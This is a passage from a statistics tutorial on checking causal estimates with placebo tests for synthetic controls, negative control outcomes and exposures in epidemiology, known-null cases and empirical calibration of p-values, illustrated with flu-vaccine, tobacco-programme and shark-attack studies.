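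The error ratio largely fixes the small-city problem because it divides each city's later error by its own earlier error. *Placebo Tests for Synthetic Controls* (Ferman and Pinto, 2017) shows that discarding poorly matched places only partly fixes it. That rule removes places that fit worse than the treated one but keeps those that fit better. The better-fitting places tend to have small later gaps, which makes the treated place look more unusual than it is.

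Ferman and Pinto then tested the ratio itself. With ideal weights, a nominal 5 percent test gave false positives between 4 and 5.5 percent of the time in their examples. The results were worse with estimated weights, which the method always uses in practice. The simulations below use 20 units, 20 periods before the intervention and no true effect.

| Situation | False alarms in a 5 percent test |
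|---|---|
| A trend affecting the treated unit shifts by one standard deviation at the date | 12.6% |
| The same trend shifts by two standard deviations | 32.1% |
| The treated unit has a tenth of the other units' noise variance | 8.9% |
| The same, with trends that persist strongly from one period to the next | 17.8% |
| The analyst reports only cases with a very close earlier fit | 10.3% |

The shifting trend causes bias because the mix doesn't fully share the treated unit's exposure to it. With 100 earlier periods instead of 20, the false-alarm rates rise to 17.4 and 41.6 percent, because the method becomes more precise and the same kind of bias stands out more. The test correctly detects an unusual gap, but the intervention didn't cause it. The distortions were smaller when the units also shared long-run trends, at 7.3 and 12.1 percent with 20 earlier periods.

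The low-noise cases arise because overfitting makes the earlier error too small, especially for a unit with little noise. Adding data reduces this problem slowly. The last row comes from a rule that most researchers would think prudent, which is to abandon a synthetic control if it fits the treated unit badly. If the fit is good, they rank the treated unit against every placebo, including those with bad fits. This selection makes the treated unit's earlier error small, so its ratio tends to be large.

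That last problem could matter for California, whose earlier error was about half the median. With the tutorial's figures, an earlier error of 6 instead of 3.2 would have given California a ratio of about 65, ranking it fourth at best, with a p-value of at least 0.10. The study's result is partly supported by a comparison that doesn't use a ratio, in which California's gap was also the largest among the 19 states with a comparable fit. But that comparison keeps only the better-fitting states, so each version of the test has a weakness that could favour California. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) warn in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls* that researchers can also search over matching variables for a significant result.

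### Repairs and what they assume

*Conformal Inference for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) compares years instead of places. For the zone, the analyst would assume no effect, fit the synthetic control to every year including 2024, and check whether the 2024 error is unusually large. With 20 earlier years, the 2024 error has a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest if the zone had no effect. Fitting all the years together also avoids comparing errors from fitted years with the error from an unfitted one. The test doesn't require that the treated city was chosen by lottery or that its errors resemble those of other cities. It is exact if the treated city's own errors are exchangeable over time, and approximately valid under weaker conditions if the method predicts the counterfactual well enough.

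In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2024) still assume that the treated unit was chosen at random, but they leave out two units at a time instead of one. This gives many more comparisons and allows useful tests at significance levels below one over the number of units. They also extend the method to units with unequal chances of treatment. The test's guarantee depends on how accurately the assumed chances describe how places came to be treated, so it suits a natural disaster better than a ballot measure.

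A weaker requirement is symmetry among only the units that the analyst uses as placebos, as in *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023). The department could then rank its city against only the few cities most like it. Units used as placebos can't also be used to build the synthetic controls, so setting aside more of them improves the ranking but worsens the fit.

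When comparison places are scarce, some researchers add placebo dates to the ranking, as *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) does. With ten comparison cities, adding nine placebo dates would lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.09 to 0.05. But the combined ranking requires errors to be alike both across cities and over time. Neighbouring dates also share much of the same data, so nine dates provide less information than nine independent cities would.

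*Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026) replaces the real placebo states with simulated ones. It fits a statistical model to data from places and years without the treatment, uses the model to generate panels of 80 artificial states, and repeats the placebo analysis 5,000 times, so p-values can be as small as about 0.0002. The paper acknowledges that this is no longer a literal permutation of observed states. If outcomes vary less in the simulated states than in real ones, an ordinary prediction error will look unusually large, and running more simulations won't correct that.

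In simulations, placebo tests can have more power than their coarse p-values might suggest. *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls* (2025) compared six tests on 1,000 simulated datasets with a true effect of −0.25 in every period after the intervention. The placebo test, built on a hybrid of synthetic control and difference-in-differences, had slightly less power than the paper's own t-test, and a subsampling method had the least. The paper's test generally had the most power among those that kept false alarms under control, but its author also designed the simulations.

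Other researchers claim less for the ranking. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024), which adapts the method to cases where the intervention also affects some comparison units, presents the ranking as a transparent diagnostic without formal guarantees about test size. On this view, California's first place means that the gap between actual and estimated outcomes after the programme began, relative to the gap before, was larger there than in any of the 38 states without a programme. Reading the 0.026 as a probability also requires accepting the assumption that the treated state was chosen by lottery.

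## Outcomes and exposures that should show no effect

Epidemiologists usually compare people rather than places, so they rarely have a pool of untreated cities to rank against the treated one. Instead, they use the same kind of records to estimate an effect they know should be zero. A flu vaccine shouldn't prevent broken bones, for example, so if vaccinated people break fewer bones than unvaccinated people, the two groups probably differ in something besides the vaccine.

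### Two conditions and a missing arrow

Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions for a negative control, which are the epidemiological versions of the no-effect and shared-bias assumptions. First, the exposure under study must not affect a *negative control outcome*, and a *negative control exposure* must not affect the outcome under study. Second, the control must have the same sources of bias as the variable it replaces.

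Epidemiologists often check the conditions by drawing a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. In a study of whether flu vaccination affects the risk of death among older people, the graph has an arrow from frailty to vaccination, because frail people may find it harder to get to a clinic, and another from frailty to death. Vaccination and death would therefore be associated through frailty even if vaccination had no effect on death.

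Hospital admissions for injuries can serve as a control outcome in the causal diagram. Frailty has an arrow to injuries because frail people fall more often, but vaccination has none. Any association between vaccination and injuries must therefore come from frailty or some other source of bias. According to *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (2026), every arrow into and out of the control outcome should resemble those of the real outcome, except for the missing arrow from vaccination, and the influences should act at the same time.

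A study of whether smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight can use the father's smoking as a control exposure. Poverty and diet may affect both parents' smoking and the baby's weight. The father's smoking should have little effect on the baby, although the mother may breathe some of his smoke. If his smoking predicts low birth weight as strongly as hers, family circumstances are the likely explanation. A much stronger association for the mother would support a causal effect. Smokers also tend to live with smokers, so the analyst should compare fathers whose partners smoke the same amount. Otherwise, the father's smoking could predict low birth weight only because the mother smokes too.

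Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, examine what happens when researchers measure the exposure or its negative control inaccurately. Suppose smoking had no effect on birth weight, but family circumstances meant that each parent's smoking was associated with a birth weight 100 grams lower. If the mother answered for both parents and guessed at the father's habits, random errors might halve the association for his smoking to 50 grams. Her smoking would then look twice as harmful as his, and a researcher could mistake the difference in accuracy for an effect of smoking in pregnancy.

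### Fewer deaths before the flu season

Many observational studies had reported that older people who had a flu vaccine were far less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson and colleagues, 2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and made the same comparison when little or no flu was circulating. A relative risk of 0.39 means vaccinated people had 39 percent of the risk of unvaccinated people. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

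| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The flu vaccine appeared to prevent 61 percent of deaths before the flu season, when there was no flu to protect against, and 44 percent during it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent benefit during the season.

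They also tried to remove the bias by adjusting for the illnesses in each person's medical records, but the bias grew, and the estimates moved further from 1 in every period. This may be because people who frequently see doctors get more diagnoses and more vaccinations, so the records make the vaccinated group look sicker than it is. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2024) recount in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* that the vaccine also seemed to reduce admissions for injuries, a second control outcome, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.75–0.91).

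The control periods show that the bias is large but not exactly how large, so these figures can't give the vaccine's real effect. Dividing the relative risk during the season by the one before it gives 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increased deaths by 44 percent. Dividing by the relative risk after the season instead gives 0.76, a reduction of 24 percent. The results differ because the bias evidently fades over the winter, perhaps because the people who were too ill to get vaccinated in the autumn soon die. Nobody knows how far it had faded by the middle of the season.

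The study doesn't show that the vaccine failed to save lives either. If flu caused 5 percent of winter deaths and the vaccine prevented half of those, the true relative risk of death from any cause would be 0.975. A bias that can produce a relative risk of 0.39 would hide such an effect.

A 2008 follow-up study used the same control to test a better adjustment. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, the vaccine at first appeared to reduce the risk of pneumonia by 40 percent before the flu season, but almost none of that apparent benefit remained once the researchers accounted for which people were frail and sick. If an adjustment brings the estimated effect before the season close to zero, there is some reason to trust the same adjustment during the season, provided the same health differences matter in both periods.

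Preventive drugs pose a similar problem, because people who take their pills reliably tend to be careful in other ways. In *Statin Adherence and Risk of Accidents*, Dormuth and colleagues (2009) studied patients in British Columbia who were taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The patients who kept taking them had fewer accidents, including road and workplace accidents. Statins themselves shouldn't prevent accidents, so if a study finds that reliable patients also have fewer heart attacks, part of the difference may be due to their caution rather than the drug.

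The same pattern appeared with COVID-19 vaccines, and its meaning was disputed. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccination and Non–COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, compared members of seven US health-care organisations and found that vaccinated people had a much lower risk of dying from causes other than COVID-19. They were reassured that the vaccines did not increase deaths, and suggested that vaccinated people had been healthier to begin with. But that explanation weakens the reassurance, because if differences in health can lower the death rate that much, they could also hide a small harm from the vaccines.

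An Israeli study reported that booster doses produced a very large reduction in COVID-19 deaths. In a 2023 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Høeg, Duriseti and Prasad pointed out that deaths from other causes were also far lower among people who had the booster. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the estimate, but it doesn't show that the booster did nothing. People in the last weeks of terminal cancer are unlikely to book a booster, and their deaths will soon be counted among those from other causes. This selection could affect cancer deaths more than COVID-19 deaths, in which case the control would exaggerate the bias in the COVID-19 estimate.

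### Acne, headaches and height

In 2007 Christakis and Fowler reported that obesity spreads through social ties. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested the standard methods of such research on traits that people are unlikely to catch from their friends. They used a survey that followed American adolescents over time, with samples of 4,300 to 5,400 who had named a friend. Their models accounted for each person's earlier health and that of the friend.

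Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found that people whose friend had acne had 1.62 times the odds of having it themselves, and people whose friend had headaches had 1.47 times the odds of having them. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height was associated with an extra 0.18 centimetres in a person's own. When they also adjusted for features of the shared environment, all three associations shrank and lost statistical significance. They advised caution about attributing similarities between friends to social influence, especially in studies that adjust poorly for the shared environment.

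Only the height result is strong evidence against the method. Its confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.26, well away from zero. The intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) are both compatible with no association. The no-effect assumption is also safest for height, because teenagers cannot make their friends taller, whereas they might pass on a habit that causes headaches, such as staying up late.

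Christakis stood by the obesity finding. In *Are your friends making you fat?*, a 2009 article in the Yale Daily News, he accepted that friends can resemble each other because similar people become friends or because they share an environment, but argued that his analysis had accounted for both. That is a fair reply, since Cohen-Cole and Fletcher ran their test on different people. They showed that commonly used methods can produce a false network effect, but not whether his version would have. The direct way to settle this would be to run his model on his data with height as the outcome.

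### Bias in who is counted and what is recorded

In *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies*, Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues (2016) extended the use of negative controls beyond confounding to two other problems. *Selection bias* comes from how people enter or leave a study, and *measurement bias* comes from how researchers record exposures and outcomes. Both can occur even in randomised trials, where random assignment removes confounding at the start.

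A trial might give water filters to half the families in a village and ask all parents how often their children have diarrhoea. Parents who are grateful for the filter may report less illness than there was. To check for this, the researchers can also ask about scrapes and bruises, which a filter cannot prevent. If parents with filters report fewer of those too, the trial has a reporting problem. This negative control will miss the problem if grateful parents underreport only the illness they know the filter is meant to prevent.

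In *detection bias*, the treatment changes how likely doctors are to notice an outcome. Patients on a drug that requires regular check-ups will have more early cancers on record, even if the drug doesn't cause cancer, because doctors examine them more often. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, explain that a control outcome for this bias must depend on the same unmeasured influences on detection as the outcome being studied. A harmless growth that doctors find at the same check-ups would work here, but a heart attack would not, because most patients who have one go to hospital whether or not they have regular check-ups.

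Núñez and Matthews add that a control outcome generally can't show which bias produced an association. In an observational study, more harmless growths among patients on the drug could mean that those patients were monitored more closely or were in poorer health from the start. A randomised trial narrows the possibilities if the researchers compare all patients by assigned group. If they compare only the patients who followed their instructions, confounding can return, because those patients chose to comply.

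Some studies compare each person's risk just after an exposure with the same person's risk at other times. Frailty and other traits cannot bias this comparison if they stay the same throughout the study, but circumstances that change over time still can. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* considers a study of hospital admissions for acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination. When the pandemic filled the hospitals, staff may have diagnosed cases late. Fractures could serve as the control outcome because they also cause severe symptoms that send people to hospital. Overcrowding should therefore delay both diagnoses in a similar way.

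### How a control can mislead

*Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) argues that we cannot safely infer confounding from a non-zero estimate for a negative control outcome, or its absence from an estimate of zero, even when the control has exactly the same confounders as the real outcome. Confounders can bias an estimate in opposite directions, and they can affect one outcome more strongly than the other.

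In an invented example, the flu vaccine has no effect, but vaccinated people are less frail than others, which lowers their hospital admissions, and quicker to see a doctor, which raises them. The figures are the changes in the apparent effect due to each difference, in admissions per 1,000 people.

| Place and outcome | Less frailty | Seeing doctors sooner | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, pneumonia | −6 | +2 | −4 |
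| Town A, injuries (control) | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Town B, pneumonia | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Town B, injuries (control) | −4 | +1 | −3 |

In town A, the control outcome shows no effect, even though the pneumonia estimate is off by 4 admissions per 1,000. The control outcome does show a spurious effect in town B, where the two biases in the pneumonia estimate cancel. A researcher who listed the shared confounders would have approved the control in both towns.

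Penning de Vries and Groenwold mention other ways to make the same mistakes. Errors in recording injuries could produce a non-zero estimate for the control outcome even without confounding. The bias could also be small for the control outcome but large for the real one. If frailty matters ten times as much for pneumonia as for injuries, even a study that can detect a difference of 1 injury per 1,000 could miss a bias of almost 10 pneumonia admissions per 1,000. The researcher therefore needs to know roughly how the two biases compare in size before deciding how precise the control analysis has to be.

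Negative controls can miss errors that shrink a real effect but leave a zero effect at zero. Suppose poor records put many vaccinated people in the unvaccinated group and vice versa. The vaccine's protective effect would look smaller than it is, but its estimated effect on injuries, the negative control, would stay at zero, because mixing two groups with the same injury rate doesn't change the rate in either. Bots and colleagues warn that negative controls can be poor at finding biases that shrink estimates towards zero, and suggest using positive controls, where researchers know that an effect exists.

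### What published studies report

Much therefore depends on the argument for a particular control, and most published studies don't give one. Bots and colleagues cite a 2024 review, by Zafari and co-authors, of 184 papers on the effects of medicines that used negative controls. In the review, 43.5 percent of papers did not specify the type of bias they were testing for, and only 4.3 percent, about eight papers, explained why the control should share the bias of the real comparison. The other papers may have used good controls, but their readers had little basis for judging how much evidence a passed test provided.

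The imbalance is partly practical. Researchers can look up whether a drug is a known cause of an illness. Bots and colleagues describe published procedures for this, which check product labels, textbooks, trials, case reports and animal studies, and can be partly automated. No such reference exists for the second condition, shared bias, which depends on who took the drug, who recorded the outcome and how the researchers designed the study.

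Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers first name the suspected bias and its expected direction, then list candidates that the exposure doesn't affect, and then check which of them have the right confounders. Researchers should also decide in advance what will count as a null result. In the flu study, they might suspect that healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, which would make the vaccine appear to prevent injuries. An apparent increase in injuries would then indicate some other problem.

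Study design can restrict the choice between a control outcome and a control exposure. In a *case-control study*, researchers recruit people with and without the outcome and look back at their exposures. To use a control outcome, they would have to recruit new people, but they can examine a control exposure in the people they already have.

Several controls can also disagree. Bots and colleagues say it is unclear how to summarise them and that averaging could hide a problem. If one control shows a 10 percent reduction and another a 10 percent increase, their average is zero, although both may reveal real biases. Bots and colleagues mention a proposal to rank the controls beforehand by how well they meet the conditions. In town A, a researcher might have ranked admissions for another infection above injuries, because frailty and contact with doctors probably affect the two infections in more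 similar proportions.

### Correcting the estimate with one control

The subtraction method described earlier removes bias by assuming that the control outcome and the real outcome are equally biased. This assumption is hard to defend when the outcomes are on different scales, such as a blood test and a yes-or-no diagnosis. Tchetgen Tchetgen's *control outcome calibration approach* avoids the assumption by using the real outcome as a stand-in for the unmeasured confounder.

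Suppose fitter people are more likely to join an exercise class, and a researcher wants to measure how much the class improves their score in a walking test. The control outcome is grip strength measured the year before, which the class cannot have changed. A person's walking score without the class, Y(0), would be a good indicator of fitness. Among people with the same Y(0), those who joined and those who didn't should have had the same average grip strength the year before.

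For people who joined, Y(0) is missing, so the researcher tries out different effects. If the class adds 2 points, Y(0) is the observed score minus 2. The researcher subtracts 2 from the joiners' scores and checks whether grip strength still differs between joiners and others with the same adjusted score. If it does, the researcher tries another value, and the estimate is the one at which the difference disappears. A regression gives the answer in one step:

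average grip strength = b₀ + b₁ × joined + b₂ × walking score

effect of the class = −b₁ / b₂

If b₁ is −2 and b₂ is 0.5, the class adds 4 points.

The method assumes that the class adds the same number of points to everyone's walking score, unless both the exposure and the outcome are yes-or-no variables. It also assumes that the score each person would have had without the class captures everything that links joining with grip strength. In calculations by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, the error grew steadily as the effect varied more from person to person. Random error in the outcome also biased the result, although it does not bias an ordinary linear regression of the outcome on the exposure. A noisy walking test is a poor indicator of fitness, so adjusting for it leaves some confounding.

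### Correcting the estimate with a pair of controls

A newer approach, *proximal causal inference*, uses a control outcome and a control exposure together as proxies for an unmeasured confounder, hence its name. In another invented example, the exposure is the flu vaccine, the outcome is pneumonia admissions during the flu season, and the unmeasured confounder is frailty. The control outcome is injuries, and the control exposure is a shingles vaccine, which less frail people are also more likely to get but which prevents neither pneumonia nor injuries.

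The analyst runs two regressions, one for each outcome, with both vaccines in each. If all the relationships are linear, the coefficients have this structure:

| Outcome | Coefficient for flu vaccine | Coefficient for shingles vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | θ + f × p | f × q |
| Injuries | g × p | g × q |

Here θ is the effect that the analyst wants. The letters f and g stand for the effects of frailty on pneumonia and on injuries, while p and q describe how frailty differs with each vaccine when the other is held fixed. Nobody can observe frailty, so f, g, p and q are all unknown. But dividing the two shingles coefficients cancels q and leaves f/g, which is how much more frailty matters for pneumonia than for injuries. The analyst can then remove the bias:

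θ = flu coefficient for pneumonia − (f/g) × flu coefficient for injuries

Suppose the regressions give these results, in admissions per 1,000 people.

| Outcome | Flu vaccine | Shingles vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | −8 | −3 |
| Injuries | −4 | −2 |

The shingles vaccine seems to prevent 3 pneumonia admissions and 2 injuries per 1,000, and both figures must come from frailty. Frailty therefore affects pneumonia admissions 1.5 times as much as injuries. The flu vaccine seems to prevent 8 pneumonia admissions and 4 injuries per 1,000. The apparent reduction in injuries is also due to frailty, so frailty accounts for 6 of the 8 pneumonia admissions (1.5 × 4). The flu vaccine's real effect is 2 fewer pneumonia admissions per 1,000, whereas simply subtracting the 4 injuries from the 8 admissions would have given 4.

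This is Rohde and Hazlett's equation with f/g in place of m. Here, the control exposure provides an estimate of m, so the analyst doesn't have to argue for a value. The estimate requires several further assumptions, which the data generally cannot confirm.

One assumption is that the graph is right to omit certain arrows for both controls. If the shingles vaccine did prevent 1 pneumonia admission per 1,000, frailty would explain only 2 of the 3 fewer admissions associated with it. The correct ratio would then be 1 instead of 1.5, and the flu vaccine would prevent 4 admissions per 1,000, twice what the analyst reports.

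The control exposure must also be informative about frailty after the analyst has accounted for the flu vaccine. If the two vaccines give almost the same information about frailty, q is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. Suppose the injury coefficient of −2 has a standard error of 1. A true value one standard error lower (−3) would put the flu vaccine's effect at 4 fewer pneumonia admissions, and a true value one standard error higher (−1) would put it at 4 more.

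Finally, the controls have to capture all of the confounding. When frailty and contact with doctors both confound the comparison, as in the two towns, a single ratio is enough only if their effects on pneumonia are in the same proportion as their effects on injuries. The general theory replaces the ratio with a *confounding bridge*, a function of the control outcome that responds to the confounders exactly as the real outcome does. For variables with a few categories, one condition is that the unmeasured confounder has no more categories than either control. Adding controls can help with complicated confounding, but each one requires its own assumptions about which causal effects are absent.

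In simulations with yes-or-no variables, Penning de Vries and Groenwold broke these conditions one at a time by giving the confounder too many categories, letting the exposure affect the control outcome, or letting the control exposure affect the real outcome. In some settings, the corrected estimate was considerably more biased than one that ignored confounding. They suggest that researchers may do better with weaker assumptions that yield only a range or the direction of the bias.

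Kummerfeld and colleagues have found a way to test part of this with data. They consider controls that neither affect nor respond to the treatment or the outcome, and are connected to them only through an unmeasured confounder. Call two such controls W and Z, the treatment T and the outcome O. If the relationships are linear and a single confounder provides the only connection, the covariances satisfy:

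Cov(W, O) × Cov(Z, T) = Cov(W, T) × Cov(Z, O)

If W is twice as closely tied to the confounder as Z is, its covariances with the treatment and the outcome are both twice as large. A control that also affects the outcome directly would normally make these two ratios differ. The procedure searches a list of candidates for sets of three that pass tests of this kind, estimates the effect with pairs of controls from those sets, and combines the results. In the paper's simulations, it did better than ignoring the confounding or choosing controls at random.

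As with any significance test, a small sample makes it easier for bad candidates to pass. The equation also covers only the paths linking the controls to the treatment and outcome, so it would still hold if a second confounder affected the treatment and the outcome but none of the controls, and the estimate would be biased. For the flu vaccine, that confounder could be living with a grandchild who brings home infections and whose parents insist that the grandparent get vaccinated, if this is unrelated to injuries and shingles vaccination.

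## Measuring a method's error rate on cases with known answers

A single placebo test can pass or fail by chance. An analyst can learn more by running the method on many *known-null cases*, where there is good independent reason to believe the effect is zero. The method's false-alarm rate is the share of these cases in which it detects an effect. Measuing that rate takes more than a handful of cases. With 20 independent cases, a method with a true rate of 15 percent, three times the intended 5, would produce at most one false alarm about 18 percent of the time.

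### Laws that nobody passed

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, counted how often the method finds an effect of a law that doesn't exist. They took survey data on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states and a year at random, and pretended those states had passed a law that year. They estimated the law's effect on wages in the usual way, then repeated this at least 200 times, with a new made-up law each time.

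About 5 percent of these laws should have shown a significant effect by chance, but 67.5 percent did in the simplest regression. This was partly because women in the same state and year share a local economy, so 500 of them aren't 500 independent observations. Allowing for this lowered the rate only to 44 percent. The rate was 49 percent in a version that also resampled the states.

Most of the remaining problem came from treating successive years as independent. A state where wages are unusually high one year tends to have high wages the next, and a law usually stays in force once passed. If a few of the chosen states happen to have high wages for a decade after the invented law, the regression counts that one coincidence as ten independent pieces of evidence. To check this explanation, Bertrand and colleagues invented laws that switched on and off at random from year to year, and the false-alarm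 rate fell to 5 percent.

The false findings averaged about 2 percent of wages, a size that would have looked believable in a published paper. Bertrand and colleagues found 65 difference-in-differences papers open to the problem in six journals from 1990 to 2000. Five of them had tried to correct for it.

Because the states were chosen by lottery, the estimates were unbiased, but their standard errors were wrong. A method could therefore do well on invented laws even if the health department's comparison city wasn't a fair comparison. Eggers and colleagues explain that the placebo cases in this kind of test have to reproduce whatever makes the real study's standard errors wrong.

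An analyst can also compare the estimate for a real law directly with the distribution of placebo estimates for invented ones, as Bertrand and colleagues suggest in a working-paper version of their study. Abadie and colleagues did something similar when they ranked California against states without a tobacco programme.

### Elections without sharks

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and beach resorts lost much of their trade. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defend their earlier book's finding that voters punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks. In four beach counties, his vote share that November was about 3 percentage points lower than his 1912 result and the rest of the state would predict (p < 0.01).

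They were replying to Fowler and Hall's *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2017), which had run a similar comparison on elections that no shark attack could have affected. Fowler and Hall took the 20 states with both coastal and inland counties and every presidential election from 1876 to 2012, and left out any state with a recent fatal attack. In each of the remaining 593 state elections, they tested whether coastal counties had swung differently from inland ones.

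The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in 27 percent of these elections and at the 1 percent level in 15 percent. In 32 percent it was at least as large as in New Jersey in 1916. Fowler and Hall therefore argue that the p-value for the shark effect should be about 0.32. The original regression treated 20 counties as 20 independent observations, although neighbouring coastal counties often swing together for reasons unrelated to shark attacks.

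Achen and Bartels reply that this placebo "would be better described as a well-known drug". They argue that everyone knows the Texas coast differs politically from inland Texas, and New York City from upstate New York, so it is no surprise that their votes sometimes swing in different directions. They also complain that Fowler and Hall name no other event that could have hurt Wilson on the Jersey Shore.

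The second complaint sets too high a standard. If coastal counties often move by 3 points for assorted reasons, a 3-point move is weak evidence for any particular reason, whether or not a critic can name the right one. The first complaint is more serious, because an error rate for 20 states isn't necessarily the error rate for New Jersey. Fowler and Hall also couldn't reproduce the whole original analysis elsewhere. It adjusted for counties run by party machines and left out one county with an unusual political history, which might remove some of the ordinary swings. In addition, only a fall would have supported the theory, and Achen and Bartels calculate that about one placebo election in seven showed a significant fall. The 0.32 is therefore a rough figure for a broad class of elections. But the original 0.01 depended on coastal counties having no shared swings at all, which is hard to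 believe given the placebo elections.

### Correcting a p-value with known nulls

Epidemiologists have turned the same idea into a routine correction called *empirical calibration*, which Martijn Schuemie and colleagues proposed in *Interpreting Observational Studies* (2014). It corrects for bias as well as wrong standard errors. As an invented example, suppose a study of health records finds that people taking a painkiller have 1.5 times the usual risk of stomach bleeding. The correction works as follows.

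1. The analyst lists drugs that nobody believes cause stomach bleeding, and applies the same method to each. Eight such drugs give relative risks of 0.80, 0.93, 1.03, 1.14, 1.26, 1.39, 1.54 and 1.79. The true value is 1 for all of them.
2. The analyst takes logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving of risk are equally far from zero. The eight logs average 0.18, which corresponds to a relative risk of 1.20. This average, μ, is the method's typical bias.
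3. The logs have a variance of about 0.062. If each has a standard error of 0.15, sampling error explains 0.0225 of that. The remaining 0.039 is variation in the bias from drug to drug, with a standard deviation τ of about 0.20.
4. The analyst compares the painkiller with this distribution instead of with zero:

z = (log estimate − μ) / √(τ² + standard error²)

The log of 1.5 is 0.405. An ordinary test divides this by 0.15, which gives z = 2.7 and a p-value of 0.007. The calibrated test gives z = (0.405 − 0.18)/0.25 = 0.9 and a p-value of 0.37. The method gave relative risks of 1.54 and 1.79 for two harmless drugs, so a relative risk of 1.5 is not unusual for it.

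Eight controls are too few in practice because they leave μ and τ uncertain. When the controls have different standard errors, the analyst gives the more precise ones more weight when fitting a normal distribution.

Adding patients to the painkiller study would reduce the standard error but leave τ at 0.20, so even a study of unlimited size would need a relative risk of nearly 1.8 to be significant. An ordinary p-value would keep shrinking as patients were added, whether the association came from the drug or from bias.

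Schuemie and colleagues replicated three published drug-safety studies, each with a different design, and applied the designs to drugs believed not to cause the outcome. Far more than 5 percent of these controls gave significant results, and calibration brought the rate back to about 5 percent. They also estimated that at least 54 percent of the significant findings in the literature they examined would lose significance after calibration. That estimate is much less certain, because it applies the errors measured in a few designs to studies that others had conducted differently.

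### A method that always answers "no effect"

A program that ignores the data and always prints "no effect" would pass every test so far, because there was no real effect to find in the invented laws, the elections without shark attacks or the harmless drugs. Only a positive control, a case with a real effect, would show that the program can't detect one.

Bertrand and colleagues created such cases by adding about 2 percent to wages in the chosen states from the year of the invented law onwards. They then counted how often each method detected the effect. In the table, "clustering by state" means calculating standard errors that allow all of a state's years to be related, and "before-and-after averages" means reducing each state's record to one average from before the law and one from after. The last column divides detections by false alarms, which shows how much a significant result should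 raise the odds of a 2 percent effect rather than none.

| Method | States | False alarms | Detections of a 2% effect | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 50 | 49% | 66% | 1.4 |
| Clustering by state | 50 | 6.3% | 26.8% | 4.3 |
| Clustering by state | 6 | 11.5% | 11.8% | 1.0 |
| Before-and-after averages | 50 | 5.3% | 16.3% | 3.1 |
| Before-and-after averages | 10 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 1.2 |

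Ordinary regression detects the most real effects, but it also finds so many false ones that a significant result is weak evidence. With 50 states, clustering detects fewer than half as many real effects, but each detection is about three times as informative. The method in the last row behaves much like the program that prints "no effect". Anyone who looked only at the null cases would choose it because its false-alarm rate is almost perfect, but with ten states it hardly responds to a 2 percent change in wages.

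Real positive controls are hard to find in health records. According to OHDSI's textbook chapter on method validity, the size of a known side effect is rarely certain and can vary between populations. Doctors who know of the side effect also act on it, for instance by keeping the drug from patients at risk, which changes the association a study would find. Schuemie's group therefore constructs positive controls too. They take a drug and an outcome believed to be unrelated, and add simulated cases of the outcome among people taking the drug until the true relative risk is, say, 2. To preserve measured confounding, a statistical model places the extra cases mostly among patients whose recorded characteristics already put them at higher risk.

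Researchers can use these controls to calibrate a confidence interval as well as a p-value. The ordinary 95 percent interval for the painkiller is 1.12 to 2.01. If the bias on the log scale does not depend on the true effect, subtracting 0.18 from the log estimate and using the larger standard error gives an estimate of 1.25 and an interval of 0.77 to 2.04.

But the bias may depend on the size of the effect, as it does when poor records mix up exposed and unexposed patients. If constructed controls with a true relative risk of 2 give 1.69 on average, the method is recovering only half of a real effect on the log scale. The analyst should then double the corrected log estimate of 0.225, which raises the relative risk to about 1.57 and widens the interval to roughly 0.6 to 4.2.

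In a 2018 paper on calibrating intervals, Schuemie's group reported that calibrated 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about 95 percent of the time in these constructed controls. However, a constructed control can reproduce only the errors its maker left in. If half the people listed as taking the painkiller never swallowed it, adding cases among everyone on the list will still produce an apparent relative risk of 2, and the method will look accurate when it is not.

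### Whether the controls resemble the real question

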